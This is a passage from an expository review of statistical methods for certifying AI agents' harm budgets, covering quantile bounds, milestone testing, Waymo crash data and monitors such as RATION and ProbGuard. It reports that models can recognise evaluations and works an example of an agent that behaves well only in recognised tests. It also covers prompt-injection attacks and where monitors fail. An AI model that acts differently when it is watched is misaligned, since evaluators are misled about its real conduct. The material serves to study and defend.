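for every x at once. The true curve then lies in a band of height 2Δ around the observed one. The upper bound on the quantile is the smallest x for which F̂(x) − Δ is at least p, and the lower bound is the smallest x for which F̂(x) + Δ is at least p.

Since F̂ is never above 1, the upper bound is finite only if Δ is at most 1 − p. At p = 0.99 and 95% confidence, this requires at least 18,445 runs (ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), rounded up), about 62 times as many as the clean-run test. At p = 0.999, it requires more than 1.8 million. The band has the same height everywhere, although the observed share varies much less near 1 than near one half, so the band is wider than necessary, especially at the high levels that matter for safety.

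An inspector who needs only an upper limit on harm can use one side of the band, which reduces the number of runs needed at p = 0.99 to 14,979. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) uses a one-sided band to bound the performance of learned robot policies. If the inspector knows the levels in advance, separate tests need far fewer runs. Limits at p = 0.95 and p = 0.99, each tested at 97.5% confidence, together need only 368 clean runs. The band is worth the extra runs when the inspector wants to choose among many levels after the test.

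Budde and colleagues added the method to MODES, a statistical model checker, and tried it on three standard models. The total is accumulated time in two of them and the number of draws in a coupon-collecting game in the third.

| Model | States | Runs | Estimated 0.3 quantile | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon collecting | 17 billion | 100 | 10 | 9 to 11 |
| Coupon collecting | 17 billion | 1,000 | 10 | 10 to 11 |
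| Leader election | 4,244 | 100 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Embedded controller | 8,548 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Embedded controller | 8,548 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

The 17 billion states were not a problem because the program only simulates runs. But 0.3 is an easy level. At 95% confidence, 1,000 runs give a finite upper bound only for levels up to about 0.957.

More runs do not always narrow the interval to a single value. When harm comes in whole units, F is a step function, and the quantile jumps wherever p crosses the height of a step. For "always quick", F(3) is exactly 0.992, so the quantile at p = 0.992 is 3. But no finite sample can rule out that F(3) is 0.99199, which would make the quantile 4, so any sound upper bound will almost always be at least 4, however many runs are made. If p lies well between two neighbouring step heights, a coarse scale of harm helps. The leader-election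 model has only three outcomes with a noticeable probability, and 100 runs were enough to determine its quantile.

### Agents tested one milestone at a time

An AI agent almost never completes a long, dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure, so testing whether it can do so takes many full runs. Some evaluators therefore divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what can be inferred about a campaign of many attempts when the agent fails every attempt in such a test. Here the violation is completing the task, and the allowance is the highest acceptable probability that the agent does so within B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone.

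The model is a chain of milestones that the agent has to pass in order. Some milestones may be checkpoints, and a failure sends the agent back to the last checkpoint it passed. Without checkpoints, every failure sends it back to the start. If every milestone is a checkpoint, the agent only has to retry the milestone it failed.

Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten tests at each. The violation allowance is 1% and the confidence level 97.5%. If the success rates are s₁ to s₄, forty failures occur with probability

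[(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)]^10.

The analysis rules out all rates for which this is below 0.025. Among the remaining rates, the product s₁s₂s₃s₄ is largest when each rate is about 0.088.

If each failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. Within B attempts, such a streak can end at B − 3 different points, so the probability of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof that calculates the risk more exactly extends this limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. The probability of completion is then at most 0.8% within 10 attempts and 1.2% within 11, so the same record certifies only 10 attempts.

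The difference grows with the length of the campaign. For a million attempts and an allowance of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failed tests if each failure erases the agent's progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps it. Whoever designs the test therefore has to know whether a real agent could keep its progress after a failure.

The forty failures come from a published evaluation of Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, but Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their result as a conditional calculation, not a finding about these models. The result depends on the assumption that, whatever happened earlier in the campaign, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than in the test. They call this the transport assumption, and the test does not check it.

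Almost all the reduction in testing comes from this assumption. If failures erase everything, the evaluator can use the forty short tests to certify 166 complete trials of the task. Without the division into milestones, the evaluator would need about 61,000 failed trials of the whole task to certify the same number, even if all trials are independent.

The assumption can fail when successes share a cause. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the agent has a leaked password that makes every attempt succeed. Tests from fresh starts would then show a 5% success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.25% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 5%. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts or reaches a milestone in a better position than the prepared one. The model also doesn't allow for routes that skip a milestone. Yanambaka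 Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone estimates were below the success rate on the whole task.

### Conditions that can fail

Tests of whole runs avoid the division into milestones, but the runs must still be independent and made under the same conditions as in use. Suppose 2% of buildings have a permanently blocked corridor, and an inspector makes all 299 runs in one building. With a budget of 6, "always quick" violates the requirement in at least 2% of runs across all buildings, yet it passes about 96% of such tests because each test samples only one building. Using a new building for each run would solve the problem.

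Choosing among policies causes a similar error. If a developer tests 20 versions of a policy and keeps the one with the lowest certified budget, the 95% confidence for that budget can fall to 0.95^20, or 36%. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by testing each version at a stricter confidence level, which in this example takes 594 clean runs per version instead of 299. Choosing a version by any method and then testing only that one on 299 fresh runs usually requires fewer runs in total.

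Retraining produces a new policy, but the earlier test runs came from the old one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) extends the old policy's guarantee to the new one by widening its margin in proportion to the largest change in the policy's output. This requires a known limit on how far such a change can shift the agent's trajectory. Without that limit, the developer has to repeat the test, using new cases if the earlier results influenced the training.

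Some agents can tell a test from normal use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 language models to sort transcripts into evaluations and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The study did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, but also cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same after saying they are being tested.

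An agent that recognises every test run and behaves perfectly in them will always pass, but recognising only some of them can also invalidate a certificate. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of test runs, behaves perfectly in those, and violates the requirement in 5% of all other runs. Its violation rate is 0.5% in the test and 5% in use, and it passes the 299-run test 22% of the time.

Changes in the environment are easier to handle if someone can put an upper bound on their effect. Vincent and colleagues show that if the probability of staying within any given budget is at most 0.005 lower in use than in the test, an inspector can certify p = 0.99 by testing for 0.995, which takes 598 clean runs. If the difference could be 0.01 or more, no number of runs is enough, because the change alone might account for the entire 0.01 probability of violation that p = 0.99 allows. An inspector can't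 estimate the difference from the test runs, so the bound has to come from other evidence, such as trials in the real environment.

### Making rare violations more frequent

Ordinary testing takes too many runs at very strict levels. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for a four-legged Go2 robot that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 runs, or one in roughly 2,800. Although the policy meets p = 0.999, it would pass the 2,995-run test only about a third of the time.

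Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more frequent in the test and corrects for this with weights. Suppose a robot crashes only on wet floors, which occur in 1% of runs. The inspector wets the floor in 500 of 1,000 tests. Each wet run receives a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each dry run a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the robot crashes in 30 wet runs and no dry ones, the estimated crash rate is 30 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary runs would produce 0.6 crashes on average.

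Estimating a crash rate from tests in chosen conditions also assumes that the inspector knows how often each condition occurs in normal use. If crashes happen only on wet floors, and the inspector assumes floors are wet 1% of the time when the real figure is 3%, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) notes that the tests also have to cover every kind of failure. An inspector who tested only wet floors would miss crashes caused by darkness on dry floors.

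Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by drawing some of the tests from normal conditions. This also limits the weights, so that none exceeds 2 if half the tests come from normal conditions. They derive an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence after a finite number of runs. In a simulation of a small drone with a failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. In a cruise-control problem, their bound approached the true rate much faster than the bound from ordinary sampling.

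Their bound is unattractive for small tests. With weights of up to 2, it needs 1,723 runs to certify p = 0.99 at 95% confidence even if none of them fails, against 299 for the ordinary test. Long runs are also a problem if the inspector changes the probabilities at every step, because the weight of a run is then the product of the weights of its steps. A weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to almost 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

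### Predicting the harm still to come

An operator may also want to know, partway through a run, whether the remaining harm budget will be enough. Conformal prediction can be used to estimate this from how wrong a predictor was in earlier runs. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, which is a slightly weaker condition than independence.

Suppose a network predicts at step 50 how much more harm a robot will cause in a run. The operator records how far the true remaining harm exceeded the prediction in each of 99 fresh runs, and adds the largest excess to the prediction in the next run. The new run's excess is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the true harm exceeds the adjusted prediction with probability at most 1%. If the robot is 3 units of harm below its limit, the network predicts 1 more unit and the largest earlier excess was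 1.5, then the adjusted prediction is 2.5 and the robot can continue.

This takes 99 runs, compared with 299 for the clean-run test, but the guarantee is weaker. The 99% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the operator might have drawn. For any one set, there is up to a 37% chance that the margin covers less than 99% of future runs. The guarantee is also an average over situations. If 1% of runs pass through a crowded hall at step 50, the prediction could be too low in every one of them. The guarantee covers only one check, at a fixed step, so an operator who checks at every step will see at least one failed prediction more often.

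An operator who uses every step of the recorded runs has more data, but steps from the same run depend on each other and are not exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this dependence by drawing steps at random from many runs. Its runs never end, so it adds up the discounted rewards over a few observed steps and estimates the rest with a learned model. The guarantee is only asymptotic, and it weakens if the model is inaccurate. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) gives intervals with a finite-sample guarantee for a policy other than the one that produced the data, but only for a discrete set of actions.

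In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many responses to a prompt a language model will give before the first unsafe one. An unsafe response may be so rare that it never appears in the test, so they decide in advance how many responses to generate for each prompt and correct for sequences that end before an unsafe response appears. This gives a lower bound on the number of responses that holds for, say, 90% of future prompts, with a stated confidence. Successive responses to a prompt may depend on each other in any way, but the prompts themselves must be independent draws from the same distribution as future ones. Prompts from ordinary users may come close to meeting this condition, but prompts from an attacker who searches for the worst ones do not.

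## Evidence from agents in open environments

Nobody can compute an agent's harm quantile exactly on a city street or in a company's e-mail system, because nobody has a complete list of the possible states of either. Statistical tests still work in principle, because they need only runs of the agent. But each run must have a clear start and end, a harm total, and a record of whether the agent reached its goal, and public records rarely include all of these.

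### Driverless cars

Among learned policies, those of driverless cars have the longest public record of harm. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues covers 56.7 million of these miles. According to Jang's summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction compared with human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

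A newer comparison, still a preprint, is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. It uses the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. These include very minor contacts, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 incidents met this standard. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

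A crash rate per mile is an average, so it stays the same whether the crashes are spread evenly or concentrated in a few places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A crash that dents a door also counts the same in the rate as one that breaks a leg.

Suppose a percentile limit applies to each trip, every trip is 5 miles long, and every crash scores 1 unit of harm. Waymo would then crash about once in 156,000 trips and human drivers about once in 50,000. With a harm budget of 0 and p = 0.99, a car could crash on one trip in 100 and still pass, which is 500 times the human rate. For the average human driver to fail and Waymo to pass, p would have to be about 0.99999. At p = 0.999999, Waymo's harm quantile would no longer be 0, and its value would depend on how severe the crashes are.

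To meet the requirement, a car must also reach its destination, but crash reports do not cover trips that ended early without a crash. If a car abandoned one trip in 1,000, its quantile would be infinite at every level above 0.999, however safely it drove.

To calculate a quantile per trip, an inspector would need the number of trips, the outcome of each one and a score for each crash. The federal files have no mileage, and Waymo is the only company that regularly publishes enough mileage data of its own. The files also don't directly record whether anyone was in the car. Jang infers this from a question about seat belts and finds that 52% of driverless crashes happened without a passenger. Someone has to decide whether an empty drive to the next pickup counts as a trip. In the crashes Jang used to compare severity, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with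 a passenger.

The quantile also depends on whether the score includes harm that other drivers cause. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

Insurance claims come closer to a harm score because each claim has a monetary value. The paper on liability pricing cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. These figures again compare averages, but insurers could in principle add up the claims from each trip.

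The rate of the most severe harms remains uncertain. The reports that Teoh and colleagues studied run to the end of 2024 and include no fatal crash. At 95% confidence, 50 million miles without a fatal crash are still compatible with a rate of up to six per 100 million miles. This calculation also assumes that a single policy drove the cars for several years, although every software update can change how they drive.

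### Limits based on past runs

Agents built on language models have no comparable record, and their tasks vary much more than car trips. One approach is to compare a new run with earlier runs of similar tasks. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to protect agents that read untrusted material, such as web pages where an attacker may have placed instructions.

RATION checks each tool call before it takes effect. Some limits, such as the permitted recipient of an e-mail or the largest permitted payment, come from the user's request. Others come from past runs without an attack. RATION allows only tools that appeared in those runs and caps three totals: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens (the pieces of text that the model processes). Each cap is the 95th percentile of that total in the past runs, or the maximum if there are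 fewer than 20 runs.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks. In the hardest set, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent under attack completed slightly more of the users' tasks with RATION than without it. In the other three sets, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The researchers also added the controls one group at a time on a set of open-ended tasks.

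| Controls in place | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits from the user's request | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Also the percentile limits | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Most of the protection comes from the limits in the user's request. In a second test of this kind, adding the percentile limits left the share of successful attacks unchanged at 6.4%. The choice of percentile also made little difference. On the open-ended tasks, 1.1% of attacks succeeded with limits at the 80th percentile, 1.4% at the 95th and 1.0% at the maximum.

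The percentile in RATION applies to tool calls and tokens, which are only proxies for harm, rather than to harm itself. An agent can read 200 files without hurting anyone but cause harm with a single call that e-mails the wrong person. Attacked runs tend to have higher totals than other runs of the same tasks, so an unusually high total is still a useful warning sign.

A limit at the 95th percentile also stops about 5% of ordinary runs by construction. With three limits, the share that exceeds at least one can range from about 5% to 15%. Small samples raise these figures. With 20 past runs, the limit is the second-highest total, and a new run from the same source has up to a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding it.

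When a run reaches one of these limits, RATION holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the limit by half. A limit of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45 after a second intervention. The percentile limits therefore make the agent reconsider an unusual run, but they do not guarantee that the total stays below a fixed number.

They also do not require the agent to finish its task. In the hardest set of tasks, the unprotected agent completed only 80.7% of requests even when nobody attacked it. Under the full specification, its harm quantile across these tasks would be infinite at p = 0.95, regardless of the harm scores.

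### A Markov chain learned from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict violations. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no conditions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away longer than permitted. Each possible combination of answers is one state.

ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In one example, 31 of the 184 transitions observed from the state with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off led to the state with the stove on, so the estimated probability is 16.8%. These estimates form a small Markov chain, which the model checker PRISM can use to calculate, from any state, the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning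 to its prompt.

This method can handle quantities that accumulate. The stove rule limits the robot's time away from the kitchen, and a traffic rule in the driving tests requires a car to stop within ten seconds of a yellow light. For rules with a deadline, Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the state, just as a budget-augmented state includes the remaining harm budget. A harm counter would work the same way but would make the chain larger.

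The household tests used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, as the agent.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Highest unsafe share if predictions were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop below θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 70% |
| Stop below θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 50% |
| Stop below θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 30% |
| Stop below θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 10% |
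| Warn below θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | – |

The bound in the last column follows from a martingale argument like the one for the shield, because the exact probability of a violation stays the same on average during a run. If this probability starts above 1 − θ, the monitor stops the agent at once. Otherwise, a violation occurs in at most a fraction 1 − θ of runs before the monitor can stop them. This assumes that stopping is always safe. All four settings that stop the agent stayed within the bound, which is loose. The bound does not apply to warnings, because the agent may continue after one.

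The strictest setting has a low rate of unsafe runs mostly because it prevents the agent from finishing. Even without a monitor, the agent completed only 59.4% of its tasks, and no setting raised that figure. If each run must complete its task, the harm quantile across these tasks is infinite at any level above about 0.6.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on simulated driving, where it issued a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. In one of those it came only 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single prediction takes. At θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but every safe run also set off an alarm at that setting.

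At θ = 0.7, an alarm means that the predicted probability of a violation has passed 30%. By the same martingale argument, exact predictions could pass 30% in every run only if at least 30% of runs ended in a violation. This may be true of scenarios designed to produce violations, but not of ordinary driving. A threshold of 0.99, corresponding to a violation allowance of 1%, would be stricter.

### Behaviour missing from the records

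The Markov chain can be wrong about behaviour that never appears in the recorded runs. For the household agent, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. If the robot has left a state ten times and there are four possible next states, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. After 1,000 observations without that transition, its probability falls to about 0.1%.

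For driving, these imaginary observations would distort the model. A car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of time steps, and some real transitions have a probability below 1 in 100,000. Wang and colleagues therefore use the observed frequencies instead, so a transition missing from the records gets a probability of zero and adds nothing to the predicted risk, even if it is dangerous.

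Neither approach helps if the chosen conditions miss the hazard. A chain that tracks only the stove, the robot's location and the time away represents an ordinary kitchen and one with a towel on the hot plate as the same. The conditions must also include everything about the past that affects what happens next, or the Markov assumption fails. Wang and colleagues state that their sampling guarantee does not cover a poor choice of conditions.

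The guarantee also needs far more data than the experiments used, which was 30 runs per chain. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, they calculate that driving would require between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs. The household tasks, which use a stronger form of the guarantee, would require between 530 and about 100,000. Even an error of 0.1 is ten times the violation allowance of 0.01 at p = 0.99.

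### Totals over many runs

A violation allowance applies to one run, but a deployed agent may make thousands. With an allowance of 1%, a policy that just meets the requirement averages ten violations in 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of no violations is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and the chance of 18 or fewer is about 99%.

To keep the chance of any violation in 1,000 runs to 1%, the operator has to reduce the allowance to about 0.001% per run, or 1 in 100,000. The 1% limit holds even if the runs are related, since 1,000 allowances of 0.001% add up to 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy stays within this allowance takes about 300,000 runs without a violation.

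Harm also adds up across runs that stay within the limit. If each run may do 3 units of harm, 1,000 runs may do 3,000 units without a violation. An operator who cares about total harm therefore needs a separate limit on it.

How the daily total of violations varies depends on whether the runs share a cause of failure. Suppose that on one day in 100, a faulty price feed makes all 1,000 of that day's runs exceed their budgets, and on other days none do. Each run still has a 1% chance of a violation, and the daily average is still ten. Tests of separate runs spread over many days would therefore give the same result as if the runs failed independently.

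Mohammadi looked for this kind of dependence in 38,452 recorded runs from two public collections of agent tasks. The external action an agent took, such as a payment or a deletion, depended mainly on the task and not on the particular agent. In one of the collections, agents with different tasks sometimes encountered the same planted instruction. On average, agents took the same external action in 84% of the runs that shared an instruction. A calculation that treats agents as independent could therefore badly underestimate how much harm they can do at once.

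### One budget for a fleet

Mohammadi's simulation illustrates this with a fleet of purchasing agents. Each agent has a $50,000 limit per order and a limit on how often it can order. The owner accepts up to $250,000 in possible losses per day. When a supplier announces a price rise, all the agents have a good reason to buy at the same time, and every order passes its individual check.

| Number of agents | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
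|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses with individual checks, as a multiple of the limit | Within the limit | 2.4 | 9.7 | 48 |
| Losses with a shared budget, as a multiple of the limit | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Before an order goes through, the system reserves part of the shared budget for the loss that could remain after refunds and other remedies, and it refuses the order if too little is left. The reserved amount is the 95th percentile of the possible loss, which is 52% of the order's value in the simulation. The average loss is 25% of the order's value, so a fully used budget leads to losses of about 25/52, or 48%, of the limit.

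Reserving the money beforehand is essential. Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker that stops the fleet once observed losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were reported instantly, but reached 2.2 times the limit when reports were delayed by 50 time steps, because the agents kept buying before earlier losses became visible.

The shared budget fails if the charges are too low. When Mohammadi halved them, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of simulated runs. Charges that are right for each order on an ordinary day can also be too low during an unusual event. In one test, the event that triggered the purchases also cut the owner's average recovery from 75% to 25% of an order's value. The average loss was then 75%, well above the charge of 52%, and the fleet exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the account still showed it within budget. Raising the charges during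 the event worked well only if the system detected the event almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps, the fleet still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten was no better than having no detection.

Charges that are too high prevent useful work. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed purchases by value went through. Even correct charges prevent some useful work. With a budget equal to the owner's limit, all routine orders before the price rise went through, but only 14% of those during the rush did. Later orders had to wait until the budget was renewed.

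### A budget for expected harm

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) also proposes a risk budget, but it defines risk as expected harm, the average of all possible harms weighted by their probabilities. CENTRY is a design for a system that monitors an AI system from the outside, estimates its risk and restricts its data, hardware or model when the risk is too high. It sets separate budgets for data, hardware and model.

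A limit on average harm treats very different policies alike. A policy that does half a unit of harm in every run and one that does 50 units in 1% of runs and none in the rest both meet a budget of 0.5.

Under CENTRY's target, the expected harm from each of the three components should stay within its budget over the next T time steps with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability describes how the expected harm might change as the system and its surroundings change, not how harm varies between runs. The policy that does 50 units of harm in 1% of runs could therefore meet the target with certainty if its expected harm never changed.

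Expected harm is easier to add up. If each of 1,000 runs has an expected harm of 0.5, the expected total is 500, even if the runs depend on one another. But this total does not show whether the harm comes in small amounts every day or all at once.

CENTRY infers expected harm from the system's behaviour because it cannot observe that harm directly. Banerjee and Raju prove that the system meets its target if the estimated probability of exceeding each budget is accurate to within a known error and there is always an intervention that keeps this probability low enough. They acknowledge that neither condition is guaranteed in practice.

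The estimates may need to be extremely accurate. One version of the result divides δ equally among the three components and all T steps. For δ = 1% and 1,000 steps, each component may exceed its budget at each step with a probability of at most about 1 in 300,000, and the error in the estimate must be no larger than that. An error of one percentage point, small for most predictions, would be about 3,000 times too large.

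### Enforcing a budget and predicting compliance

Like a shield, a system that enforces a budget works for any policy, trained or untrained, without information about how the agent chooses its actions. If every harmful action has to pass through the account, and no charge is lower than the harm that follows, total harm stays within r in every run. Mohammadi distinguishes two guarantees. The account itself keeps the sum of the charges within the budget, but the actual losses stay within it only if the charges are correct.

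*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar system based on insurance. The system sets a price for each action that has an outside effect and deducts it from a reserve. If too little is left, it replaces the action with a safer one, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out or sending a large refund to a person for approval. In a test on a live database, this prevented losses with three language models when the reserve was small. The models differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal, so they would need different reserves for the same work.

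Setting the charges is hard because the system must set each one before anyone knows what the action will lead to. A charge at the 95th percentile is too low for one action in 20. In a run with 20 actions, the chance that at least one causes more harm than its charge could be as high as 100%, although lower harm from the other actions may offset the excess. To keep that chance to 1%, each charge would have to be at the 99.95th percentile. Chen's system divides the permitted error among the actions in the same way.

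Prediction means estimating whether the policy will stay within the harm budget without a system to enforce it. An inspector can score the harm after each test run, when the consequences are easier to see, and does not need a harm value for every possible action. But the test runs have to resemble later use, including any events that affect many agents at once, and a certificate based on them cannot stop a run that is going wrong.

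The two approaches can be combined. If an account with correct charges keeps harm within r, a run can break the requirement only by missing its goal. The inspector then only has to test whether the agent, with the account in place, completes its task with probability p. At p = 0.99, 299 tasks completed without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence. This test would reveal excessive charges, because the agent would run out of budget too often, but finding charges that are too low requires a separate comparison with actual losses.

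This combination suits agents that send payments or delete files, because software can hold each action until it has checked the account. It is less suitable for driving, because a car at speed cannot pause for a check before each movement, and refusing to act can also cause a crash.
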